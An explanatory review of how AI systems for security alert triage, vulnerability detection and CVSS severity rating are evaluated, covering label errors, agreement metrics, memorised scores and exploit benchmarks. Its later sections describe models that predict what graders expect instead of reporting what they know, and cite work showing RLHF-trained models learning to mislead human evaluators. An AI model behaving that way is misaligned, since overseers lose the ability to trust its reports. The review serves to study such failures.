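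Semgrep explains its choice openly, and the choice is defensible, since ignoring a real flaw is usually worse than investigating a false one. But on another page Semgrep uses 96% for a "false positive confidence rate", which appears to mean how often Assistant is right when it dismisses a finding. That is a different quantity, and the benchmark figures suggest it would be nearer 92%.

User feedback on the early version suggested agreement of over 90%, but the benchmark showed about 55%. Semgrep suspected that disappointed users had moved on without commenting. The audits that Li and Jayaram describe may have similar problems, because customers see the verdict before they judge it and may audit only some of the decisions.

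Even if 96% of all dismissals are right, the number of missed flaws could be large. Assistant filtered out about 60% of new findings as false. At that rate, it would dismiss 6,000 out of 10,000 findings, and 240 of those would be real flaws. That is 12% of the real flaws if there were 2,000, and 48% if there were 500. Li and Jayaram warn that a product can look accurate by calling everything false. The share of Claude's findings that reviewers confirmed as real covers only positive verdicts, so it leaves out every flaw Claude failed to report.

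### Tests with known attacks

Researchers can avoid relying on analysts' opinions by replaying attacks they know took place. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues did this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using four days of recorded activity from a test network. They labeled an alert as an attack if it matched a logged step of the attack, as 225 of the 1,247 alerts did. Each AI system saw one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before dismissing it or escalating it to an analyst.

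They compared five common ways of organizing an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They then built a system called AIDA, in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The table shows three of the five approaches, AIDA and two simple rules for comparison. The agreement figures are calculated from the published counts and rates.

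| System | Attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 225 | 0 | 82.0% |
| Model checks its answer with follow-up questions | 158 | 69 | 81.8% |
| Majority of three investigations | 122 | 3 | 90.0% |
| Single short investigation | 91 | 1 | 92.6% |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 98.5% |
| Escalate alerts from two detection rules | 5 | 0 | 99.6% |

A single short investigation reached 92.6% agreement while missing 40% of the attacks. AIDA raised agreement by only six points but cut missed attacks from 91 to 7.

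Many of the misses came from treating an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, the systems dismissed 1,148 alerts after their searches returned nothing, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct. But 82% of all the alerts were benign, so an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. An evaluator who looked only at agreement could mistake these dismissals for sound judgment.

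The table's last row shows that reliable labels don't guarantee a good test. In this recording, two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those rules would have beaten AIDA without investigating anything, but it would do badly on a network where broken links also trigger the rules. AIDA still did well on a second recording with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20.

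In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services replayed attacks in cloud accounts to test the company's own investigation agent, so the evaluation is not independent. The agent caught 97.1% of 475 attacks and cleared 73.4% of 319 false alarms, although the breakdown by attack type implies that it cleared only about 69%. It did worst on alerts about malicious files, clearing fewer than half of the harmless ones. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to limited records of what happens inside a virtual machine.

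The agent's overall agreement was 87.5%, but 60% of the cases were attacks. If only 1% were, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 74% agreement, and fewer than 4% of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks. The same change in mix would raise Opus 4.6's agreement on CrowdStrike's alerts from 67% to 97%. The two systems were tested on different alerts, so we can't tell which is better, but a ranking by agreement would depend on how common attacks were.

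A small number of attacks also makes a good result uncertain. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 34 of 35 alerts, or 97.1%. Only five of the alerts were attacks, and it caught four, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 38% to 96%. On another set of 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, it caught 48 attacks and raised no false alarms, which is much stronger evidence of competence.

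### Do analysts agree about the same alert?

Analysts can agree closely when they have time and good evidence. For SIR-Bench, one engineer labeled each case and a second reviewed it, drawn from a group of five with three to eight years' experience in incident response. They agreed on 94.2% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87, but the second engineer may have been reluctant to overrule the first.

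Results from working analysts are less reassuring. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports on 13,798 decisions by four analysts. On an unranked queue, kappa was −0.021, no better than chance, and escalation rates ranged from 17.2% to 62.2%. When software had ranked the queue well, kappa was 0.588. Agreement with one of these analysts on the unranked queue would be very weak evidence of whether a model could recognize an attack.

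The same study's main dataset contains 74,909 alerts with analysts' verdicts. The categories that the monitoring software assigned to these alerts almost reproduced the verdicts. Given a random threat and a random harmless alert, the category would rank the threat higher about 99.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero kappa unless the figures describe different sets of alerts. The categories may be very accurate, or the analysts may tend to follow them. Ghifiardi and Rachman also warn that past verdicts may have shaped the categories. In either of the last two cases, a model that copied the category would score well without providing a second opinion.

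### Wrong labels in vulnerability datasets

Many of the labels researchers use to classify code as vulnerable or not are wrong, even though vulnerability also sounds like a matter of fact. Several popular datasets label a function (a named block of code that does one job) as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but a fix often changes other functions too. One fix to the compression library Zstandard changed four functions, and the dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. In three of them, the fix had only added debugging messages.

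Five groups have audited such labels. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each group found to be correct.

| Audit | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 54% | 80% | – |
| *DiverseVul* | 25% | – | 60% |
| *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* | – | 24% | – |
| Risse and colleagues | 39% | 47% | 65% |
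| Zhang and Chen | 40% confirmed, 43% rejected | – | 56% confirmed, 11% rejected |

Estimates of Devign's label accuracy range from 24% to 80%, partly because the auditors used different criteria. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) accepted a label if the code was relevant to the reported flaw. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, rejected a label if the flaw couldn't be recognized from the function alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, asked whether the function was the source of the flaw. Their two reviewers agreed on 82% of functions before discussing the rest. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) found that 94% of the labels in another dataset were correct, so careful manual labeling can work.

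*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested labels by running the code. Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilt old versions of each program, tried to trigger the flaw and repeated the attempt on the fixed version. For the Zstandard function that was actually at fault, the old version wrote a byte past the end of its memory buffer, and the fixed version returned an error. Across 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets, this process confirmed 57.2%, rejected 19.0% and left most of the rest undecided. Two human reviewers who hadn't seen the model's verdicts supported 545 of the 581 they checked.

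A working trigger is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed attempt to trigger one is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because another input might have worked. This is why Zhang and Chen left so many labels undecided. "Not vulnerable" labels usually rest on even weaker evidence, since they often mean only that nobody has reported a flaw.

On BigVul, the model's verdicts matched the manual labels from Risse and colleagues 77.2% of the time, while manual labels from two separate human studies matched each other 77.1% of the time. By agreement alone, the model looks about as reliable as another human reviewer. In 17 of its 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the model had triggered a fault in a function they considered secure. They had judged that the reported flaw lay in another function, or that the change wasn't a security fix. Both verdicts can be right, because the model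 was looking for any security fault in the function, not only the reported one.

Correcting the labels can greatly change a model's score. LineVul, a vulnerability detector, had 91% precision on BigVul's original labels, meaning that 91% of the functions it flagged were labeled "vulnerable". The same trained model had 47% precision on the corrected test set, which also leaves out undecided cases. Agreement can still be inflated when the labels are correct. In the combined corrected dataset, 97.04% of functions are labeled "not vulnerable", so always giving that answer would be right more often than any of the five detectors Zhang and Chen tested. The best of them found only 40% of the vulnerable functions.

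### Code that nobody can judge alone

Risse and colleagues found a more basic problem. For all 151 functions in their sample that really were vulnerable, reviewers needed code or other information from outside the function to establish the flaw. For example, one function from a machine-learning library divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. Whether this can happen depends on whether the callers check the number first. For 82 of 90 functions labeled "secure", the researchers could also invent a surrounding program that made the function vulnerable.

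Yet 88% of the 81 surveyed studies asked models to judge functions in isolation. Models can still score well because the datasets contain accidental clues. A simple classifier that saw only word counts reached an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published system. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so some datasets are easier to exploit than others.

One remedy is to give the model the missing code. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) supplies the functions that call the one under review, the functions it calls and the shared data it uses. Another is to ask for an explanation instead of a yes or no. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has the model explain potential flaws that depend on how the rest of the program uses the function, then counts how many known vulnerabilities those explanations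 match. It also tests the model on the patched version of each function. For the division function, a useful answer would be that it crashes if a caller passes zero, which a developer can check by looking at the callers.

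## How can a model match the raters without judging severity correctly?

A model can match human raters by learning what they usually choose, even when that choice is wrong. An evaluator who only counts matches can't detect this and will rank the copying model above one that judges every flaw correctly. There is good evidence that models learn raters' conventions for security ratings and can recall some published scores. The evidence that models learn to persuade their graders comes from other tasks.

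### A convention that is wrong 150 times in 1,000

Suppose several raters score 1,000 vulnerabilities from short descriptions, and all of them choose "None" for Privileges Required whenever a description mentions a remote attacker. This leads to the right severity for 850 flaws. The other 150 require the attacker to have administrator rights, so they should score 7.2 (high), but the raters give them 9.8 (critical).

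| Model | Agrees with the raters | Correct severity |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the convention every time | 1,000 (100%) | 850 (85%) |
| Judges every flaw correctly | 850 (85%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Copies the convention but misreads 150 of the other flaws | 850 (85%) | 700 (70%) |

Agreement ranks the first two models in the wrong order. The careless copier in the last row gets 30% of the flaws wrong and still ties with the model that makes no mistakes.

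An evaluator might think the correct model is biased toward underrating severity, because its rating is lower than the raters' in all 150 disagreements. Asking more raters wouldn't help if they share the habit, and calculating kappa wouldn't help either, because the copying model gets a kappa of 1. The two models give the same answer on the other 850 flaws, so the evaluator can tell which is correct only by finding the true answer for some of the 150.

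If the raters had instead made 150 careless slips, a model trained on their ratings couldn't predict which flaws they would get wrong. It would do best to learn the usual answer for each kind of flaw, and it could then be right on all 1,000 flaws while agreeing with the raters on only 850. Training therefore tends to filter out scattered mistakes and preserve shared habits.

### Training on published scores

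The scope metric is the clearest example of a model learning a convention from labels. In tests by Pan and colleagues, general-purpose models without worked examples usually got the scope of stored XSS flaws wrong, while a system trained on past labels never did.

Their results for scope across the whole test set show a similar pattern. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 scored −0.06 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.65. XGBoost, a standard statistical method with no general knowledge of how attacks work, scored 0.82 after training on past labels.

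FIRST's guidance supports the NVD's usual answer for stored XSS, so XGBoost learned the right answer by learning the NVD's convention. If the NVD's analysts had usually given the opposite answer, the same training would have taught XGBoost the wrong answer just as well.

EAVA, the system that Pan and colleagues built, also learned by trial and error. It answered each training question five times and received a reward for each answer. For a valid answer in the right format, the reward was

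Reward = 1.5 − (steps from the NVD's value / largest possible number of steps)

The NVD rated the ZIP flaw's loss of availability "high" without support in the report. If a flaw like that were in the training set, EAVA would earn 1.5 for "high", 1.0 for "low" and only 0.5 for "none", the answer that best fits the report. The formula does not take into account whether the answer fits the report.

EAVA still output "none" for the ZIP flaw. Training on NVD labels therefore doesn't make a model repeat every doubtful label, because a single odd label gives it no pattern to learn.

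A convincing explanation doesn't rule out copying. A larger model wrote explanations for EAVA's training after seeing the NVD's values. Two experts checked 400 of them and found that 391 were grounded in the report and supported the assigned value. They didn't check whether the value itself was right, so the result mainly shows how easily a model can write a convincing case for an answer it has already been given.

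Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*. They similarly argue that high accuracy in CVSS results generally mostly shows that models can learn the structure of the metrics, not that they judge severity better than a human analyst.

### Remembering a known flaw's score

A model may have read the published score of a well-known flaw during training. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested how much this matters on 1,000 CVEs from 2024. Adding the affected product and weakness type to the prompt made little difference to accuracy, but adding the CVE number greatly increased it. The researchers attribute this increase to models retrieving the known vector instead of working it out.

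They removed the number for their main experiment, but a model might also recognize a distinctive description, and they concede that they can't rule out partial exposure. They argue that recall isn't the main explanation because models did worse when a description lacked important details. That is reasonable evidence against pure recall, but it isn't evidence of sound judgment, because a model that relied on telltale words would also do worse without them.

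*On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), an industrial case study, treats its results as an upper bound because the models' training data probably included public CVEs and their scores.

There is also evidence that memory explains less of the agreement with raters than one might fear. Ullah and colleagues describe a study of vulnerability prioritization in which models did better on flaws published after their training data ended. Recall can't explain that difference, although the newer flaws may have been easier. The general-purpose models that Pan and colleagues tested did much worse than EAVA, even though they could have seen some of the test flaws in training.

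A model that has memorized a score has also memorized any mistake in it. If a developer had collected training data while the NVD listed the invented SQLite flaws, a model could have learned to rate bugs that never existed as "critical".

### Wording and weakness type

A model can also guess the usual score from the kind of flaw described. This works often enough that the word-based classifier tested by Dixit and colleagues came close to their trained language model. Both overused 9.8, the most common critical score. The NVD gave it to 10.5% of the test flaws, while the classifier gave it to 17.7% and the language model to 20.0%.

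The guess fails when a flaw is milder than others of its type. The language model's scores were off by an average of 0.53 points on flaws that the NVD rated critical and 2.90 points on flaws it rated low. One of the low-severity flaws was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Such flaws are often serious, but according to the last sentence of its description, this one could do only limited harm. The model scored it as a typical heap overflow and seems to have given that sentence little weight.

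Some vulnerability descriptions contain too little detail to judge severity. The entry for CVE-2024-0057, for example, consists of the names of three Microsoft products followed by "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". A model or rater using that text alone has to base the score on what similar flaws usually get.

Experienced people also guess from precedent. Pan and colleagues discuss reports of memory errors that show how to trigger the fault but not what an attacker could do with it. For one such flaw in the GPAC project, the best available guide was an older memory error in the same project, and the two have the same values for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Reusing the older values is a sensible way to estimate the new ones, but it adds no evidence about the new flaw. If the rater and the model both do this, their agreement shows only that they relied on the same precedent.

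### Predicting what a human would say

Developers also train models on human approval. Graders score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. For severity ratings, the closest experiment is EAVA's training, but its rewards came from stored NVD labels, not from graders reading its answers. The concern about training on graders' approval is based on a general argument and on experiments with other tasks.

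*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the argument with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a robber replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture still looks fine. To forecast that picture, the predictor has to represent the theft somehow. The developers want access to that knowledge, so they add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened.

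Training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a **direct translator**, a reporter that translates what the predictor has computed into terms people understand. It could also produce a **human simulator**, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. In the training cases, both are always right. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, in which case the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

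The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in the training cases, so people's judgments in those cases give no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. If people make mistakes in them, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

In the example with 1,000 flaws, a model might read the code and find that only administrators can reach the vulnerable function. If its graders have read only the description, they expect "none" for privileges required. A model that reported its findings would lose points on 150 flaws, while one that predicted the graders' answer would lose none.

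This argument is about what could happen, not how often it does. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They also limit the problem to clear questions of fact where the model has information that would support a better answer than the one it gives. Whether an attack needs an administrator's account is usually a clear question of fact, but whether a flaw deserves "high" or "critical" often isn't, because there may be no fact that settles the rating. And a model that has seen only the description may copy the raters because it has no more information than they do.

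### Experiments on copied errors and persuasion

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones, errors included. The strong models usually became more accurate than the weak models that supervised them, though less accurate than if they had been trained on correct answers. Larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. In some tests, accuracy rose and then fell during training as the strong model began to fit the wrong answers. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than a weak model's errors.

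*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained for human approval. The training made them no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but it made them better at convincing people that their answers were right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

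The people in that experiment had only about 3 to 10 minutes per answer. CVSS users take about five minutes per assessment, so a similar effect could plausibly occur in severity ratings when the grader only reads the model's report. A grader who runs the attack would be harder to mislead about the facts, but might still accept exaggerated claims about its possible consequences.

A model that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in a question and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the correct answer even when the name was Bob. The experiment shows that a model can copy an error and still retain the right answer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary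 training has this result, because the mistakes were deliberate.

More recent work tries to bring out such knowledge during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that shows a model evaluations of varying quality and tells it which standard applies to each. The aim is to later ask the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. A developer could try this with severity by labeling each training rating as coming from a quick reading, a reproduced attack or the maintainer's review. The model would still have to extrapolate to an evaluator it had never seen, and the training would not teach it to drop a habit that all three groups of raters shared.

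### Raters who consult AI

When raters consult an AI, its errors can also end up in the labels. Suppose that people working alone misjudge a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time, and a model always makes the same mistake. If raters accept the model's answer without checking in 30% of cases, the share of wrong labels rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%, which makes the wrong answer the most common one. A later model trained on those labels would probably learn the wrong answer, and would agree with the raters more often than a model that judged these flaws correctly.

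There is little direct evidence for security ratings. The practitioners who reviewed EAVA's ratings had seen its answers first, and Pan and colleagues concluded that EAVA was unlikely to mislead them. EAVA may have led someone to a wrong answer in six cases, not counting those in which the NVD's value was doubtful or the public information couldn't settle the matter. No comparison group rated the same flaws without EAVA, so the practitioners might have made the same mistakes without it.

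Ullah and colleagues found that none of the 23 studies they reviewed measured whether a model's explanations change analysts' triage decisions. The best evidence of such an influence therefore still comes from crowdworkers on other tasks, who tended to stay close to the labels a model suggested. The question is hard to study from public records because published scores don't normally show whether the rater used AI.

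### Is following the convention a mistake?

Defenders of agreement can reply that CVSS is a set of agreed rules. Feng and colleagues stress that each metric has a formal definition that raters must apply instead of the everyday meaning. Crossing a security boundary raises a flaw's score because a committee decided that it should, and no experiment on the flaw could reveal that rule. A model that ignores scoring conventions is therefore a bad CVSS rater, just as a referee would be bad at the job if he worked out for himself what should count as offside.

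Copying the raters is acceptable if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model resembles professionals. For example, a company that wants reports sorted the way its analysts would sort them has no reason to object, as long as the model keeps matching the analysts on new flaws.

Matching the raters is only partial evidence that a model applies the scoring rules correctly, because the raters' habits don't always follow the written rules. The NVD's usual scope rating for stored XSS does follow them, but most of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues got the scope of the XSS flaws wrong. A model that copied those users would make the same mistake. Where the rules are ambiguous, as with the attack vector for some malicious documents, following the usual practice may be the best anyone can do.

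The reply fails if the ratings are meant to track danger. Agreeing on how to score a flaw doesn't change what an attacker can do with it. Scoring conventions can also change while the flaws stay the same, as when curl raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

### Flaws published after training

To rule out recall, an evaluator can test a model on flaws published after its training data ended. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Java programs, labels a test flaw "risky" for a given model if it was published before that model's training cutoff, because the model may have memorized it, and "clean" otherwise. Splitting a dataset by date isn't always enough. Pan and colleagues trained EAVA on older flaws and tested it on newer ones, but they started from a version of Llama whose general training data extended past the publication of some test flaws.

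*Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows two ways to check for recall. The researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimate how often various AI agents succeed on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal estimate, with descriptions and other agents' results | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| No descriptions or other results, so memory only | 18.9 | 13.4 |
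| Normal estimate, only agents with results published after the cutoff | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Memory alone gave much worse estimates, and performance on new results was only slightly worse than on the full set. The last row covers just 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus, so a modest benefit from memory could have gone undetected.

An evaluator could adapt both checks to CVSS by first giving the model only a CVE number, then comparing its accuracy on descriptions from before and after its training cutoff. Newer flaws may be easier or harder to score, so the evaluator could also test a word-based classifier trained only on flaws older than both sets. If the classifier's accuracy changed by the same amount as the model's, the change is probably due to a difference in how hard the flaws are to score.

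A model that scores well on new flaws may still just be following the raters' conventions, because a habit learned from flaws found in 2024 works just as well on those found in 2026.

### Cases where the convention is known to be wrong

A more direct test uses flaws whose usual rating someone has shown to be wrong, for example with a working exploit that shows what access the attacker needs. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the vault, where a trusted person operates it, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. In security, a researcher could write small programs with planted flaws, some of which only an administrator can reach, and describe them in the vague language of a typical CVE entry.

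The model must also receive the code or a running copy of the program, because even a perfect judge would have to guess without the fact that determines a flaw's severity. The test should include ordinary flaws for which the convention gives the right severity. Otherwise, a model that contradicted the raters every time would score very well.

Even a small set of such cases is informative. If a model follows the convention in 17 of 20 cases, its estimated rate of doing so is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to distinguish this model from one that usually goes by the evidence.

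Christiano and colleagues point out a limit of this approach. In their example, the operator could exploit any of a hundred software weaknesses to tamper with the camera. An ordinary observer might think of three and miss the one the operator used. A model that imitated a tireless observer who checks all hundred would pass the test, although it would still be predicting human judgment. For severity ratings, that would be a very good result, as long as a careful expert could understand the flaws.

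### Changing the wording or the facts

An evaluator can test whether a model relies on telltale phrases by rewriting a description without changing its facts. The new version might explain the steps of the attack instead of naming the weakness. A second person should confirm that both versions contain the same information. The evaluator also needs to run each version several times, since a model can give the same text different ratings.

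Feng and colleagues tried a fixed report format, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for the email flaw. But the format also separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, so it isn't a clean test of wording alone.

A model that gives every heap overflow 9.8 will give the same rating however the description is worded, so a stable rating doesn't prove good judgment. The evaluator should therefore also change one fact and leave the rest of the description as it was. For example, adding "only administrators can open this page" to the description of a 9.8 flaw should lower the score to 7.2. A model that relies on the weakness type will still answer 9.8.

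### Changing the rule

An evaluator can also change the written rule while keeping the flaw the same. For a stored XSS flaw with a published score of 5.4, the evaluator could state in the prompt that, for this exercise, a visitor's browser counts as part of the website. The damage then stays inside one security boundary, so the scope becomes "unchanged" and the score falls to 4.6. The attack hasn't changed, so the model should still describe it the same way.

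| Model's behavior under the new rule | Where it places the malicious code | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | Runs in the visitor's browser | Unchanged | 4.6 |
| Repeats the learned label | Runs in the visitor's browser | Changed | 5.4 |
| Alters the facts to suit the rule | Runs on the server | Unchanged | 4.6 |

Both scores are medium, so an evaluator who looked only at the severity level would see no difference between the three rows. Checking the score isn't enough either, because the model in the last row reaches 4.6 by getting the attack wrong. The evaluator has to ask for the facts and the vector separately.

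The closest existing test changes the product instead of the rule. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) includes a benchmark that pairs CVEs from 2025 with products that contain the flaw. Security experts rescored each flaw for each product, because severity can depend on how a vendor configures or compiles the software. A model that repeats the public score will be wrong wherever the experts changed it. But the answer key is again expert opinion, so a model could still earn points by matching those experts' habits.

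## What evidence other than expert opinion can check a severity rating?

A working attack can show what a flaw lets an attacker do, and records of real attacks can show which flaws attackers have used. Neither can prove that a flaw is high rather than critical, because a severity level also depends on a committee's decisions about how much each fact should count. But when two raters disagree about a fact, an evaluator can often test which of them is right.

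### Is there a true severity?

People use "severity" to mean at least three things: what an attacker can do with a flaw, how likely an attack is, and how much harm it would cause in a particular place. For the MinIO flaw, anyone with a copy of the software can test whether the attack needs a root token. How likely a token holder is to misuse the token depends on who that person is, and the harm depends on whether the storage cluster contains holiday photos or medical records.

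CVSS base scores cover only what the attacker can do. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that SSVC, the decision-tree alternative, also covers likelihood and local harm, using factors such as whether attackers can reach the system.

A company that cares about likelihood and harm could estimate

Expected loss = probability of a successful attack × loss if it succeeds

Suppose a flaw in an obscure program has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of leading to a $1 million loss, while a flaw that ransomware gangs already use has a score of 6.5 and a 20% chance of leading to a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000 for the first and $40,000 for the second. The SANS Internet Storm Center uses a similar pair of flaws to show why a CVSS score is a poor guide to what to investigate first. Both scores can be correct, since CVSS isn't meant to estimate loss.

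So "true severity" means something only once someone has said which of these things they want to measure. Even then, some of it is a matter of choice, because no experiment can show how many leaked records are as bad as an hour of downtime.

### How well the CVSS equation captures expert opinion

NIST IR 8409, by Mell and colleagues, found that official CVSS scores were on average 0.13 points from scores consistent with the opinions of 12 CVSS maintainers. This result measures agreement with expert opinion, so it does not prove that the scores are accurate.

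1. Each expert compared CVSS vectors two at a time and chose one of five answers, from "much less severe" to "much more severe". The experts were to use their own judgment, not the existing scores. They took 3.5 hours on average.
2. A program combined the 12 sets of answers by vote. Each pair of opposing votes became one vote for "equal", so four votes each way plus two for "equal" counted as six for "equal". The result was a ranking of the 66 vectors in 16 groups.
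3. The researchers looked for scores that fitted this ranking and were as close as possible to the official ones. To minimize the average gap, they started by giving every vector in a group the median of the group's official scores, then adjusted any that broke the ranking.

By this measure, 65 of the 66 vectors had the right severity level. The exception had an official score of 6.8 (medium), while the closest consistent score was 7.2 (high). The official score is 0.2 points below the high range, well within the 0.5 points that the CVSS specification allows.

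This comparison favors the equation, though, because the experts supplied an order and some rough distances, and the researchers then chose the scores that fit the equation best. Individual experts also differed much more than you would expect from the 0.13 figure. On average, two experts gave inconsistent answers for 22.5% of the pairs, and for 14.4% they disagreed about which vector was worse. One expert who repeated the exercise was inconsistent with their own first answers on 27.9% of the pairs. The vote smoothed out most of this inconsistency. The study also did not test 2,430 less common vectors.

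The 0.13 result is good evidence that the equation scores common flaws the way its maintainers want. But the procedure doesn't depend on what attackers do, so it would have produced the same number even if every loss last year had come from flaws rated medium.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced crash or memory error | The bug exists | Whether an attacker gains anything |
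| Working attack | At least this much damage is possible | Whether worse is possible, and whether anyone will try |
| Patch | The maintainer changed the code | How serious the flaw was |
| List of exploited flaws | Attackers have used the flaw | How much harm they did, and which attacks nobody noticed |
| Exploit-prediction score | An attack looks likely or unlikely | Whether it happens, and what it would cost |
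| Recorded losses | Harm in one place | Harm elsewhere, and losses nobody reported |

### Crashes and memory errors

A memory-error detector reports when a running program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues consider one such tool, AddressSanitizer, a perfect way to separate real memory bugs from imagined ones. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs from tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

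A detector can confirm that a memory error exists, but not how severe it is. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, which processes video for many large services. An attacker could use it to crash the program and write a few bytes to the wrong place in memory. The detector confirmed the error, but the severity rating still rested on expert opinion. Carlini and colleagues judged that the flaw was not critical, because turning it into a working attack would be hard.

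A detector also finds only one family of flaws. For example, a memory-error detector would not report that a website lets users change their email address without a password, because that flaw doesn't corrupt memory.

### Graded attacks

A graded test measures how far an attack gets. Carlini and colleagues use a five-tier scale that runs from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. They ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused well over 200 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful in the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs.

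*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer benchmarks by academic researchers. ExploitBench covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Software checks each attack for 16 capabilities, with no human or AI judge. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. A model succeeds if it runs unauthorized code and retrieves a secret string.

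The benchmarks grade models, but an evaluator could use the same methods to check severity ratings. If a rater says a flaw can't lead to a loss of integrity, but a test attack alters protected data, the rater is wrong, even if other professionals agree with the rating.

A successful attack helps check a flaw's severity rating only if it uses that flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it got in another way. A patch is little evidence of severity, but it can help here because an attack that works on the old version and fails on the patched one probably depends on the flaw. The test also has to match normal use. ExploitGym's standard runs switch off some security defenses, so a success there may overstate what an attacker could do to a typical installation.

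### When an attack fails

Failed attacks are much harder to interpret. The table compares two Claude models, released within months of each other, on the same sets of flaws.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Firefox flaws, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Full control in ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Success through the intended flaw in ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

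An evaluator who relied on Opus 4.6 would have concluded that almost none of these flaws were dangerous. Mythos Preview's failures are also weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, since a later model or a patient human might succeed.

A tester's failure to exploit a flaw counts for more if the tester usually succeeds when success is possible. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a flaw allows full control. If the tester succeeds on half of the flaws that allow it, a failure lowers the chance to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50), or about 33%. If the tester never succeeds, a failure leaves it at 50%. The evaluator should include some flaws that people have already exploited, to estimate how often the tester succeeds.

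A successful attack shows that a flaw can do at least that much damage. Finding what blocks an attack, such as a required administrator account, is better evidence that a rating is too high than counting failed attempts.

### Lists of exploited flaws

The US agency CISA has published a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since November 2021. A KEV entry is strong evidence that a flaw is usable in practice, but it doesn't show how many victims there were or what they lost. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), staff update the list by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that attackers use on a weekend can take two or three extra days to appear. VulnCheck, a private company, maintains a similar list.

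A flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not have noticed or reported an attack. Listings are also rare. In one large group of CVEs from 2025 that weren't yet on the list 30 days after publication, about one in a thousand were added in the next 180 days.

### Exploit-prediction scores

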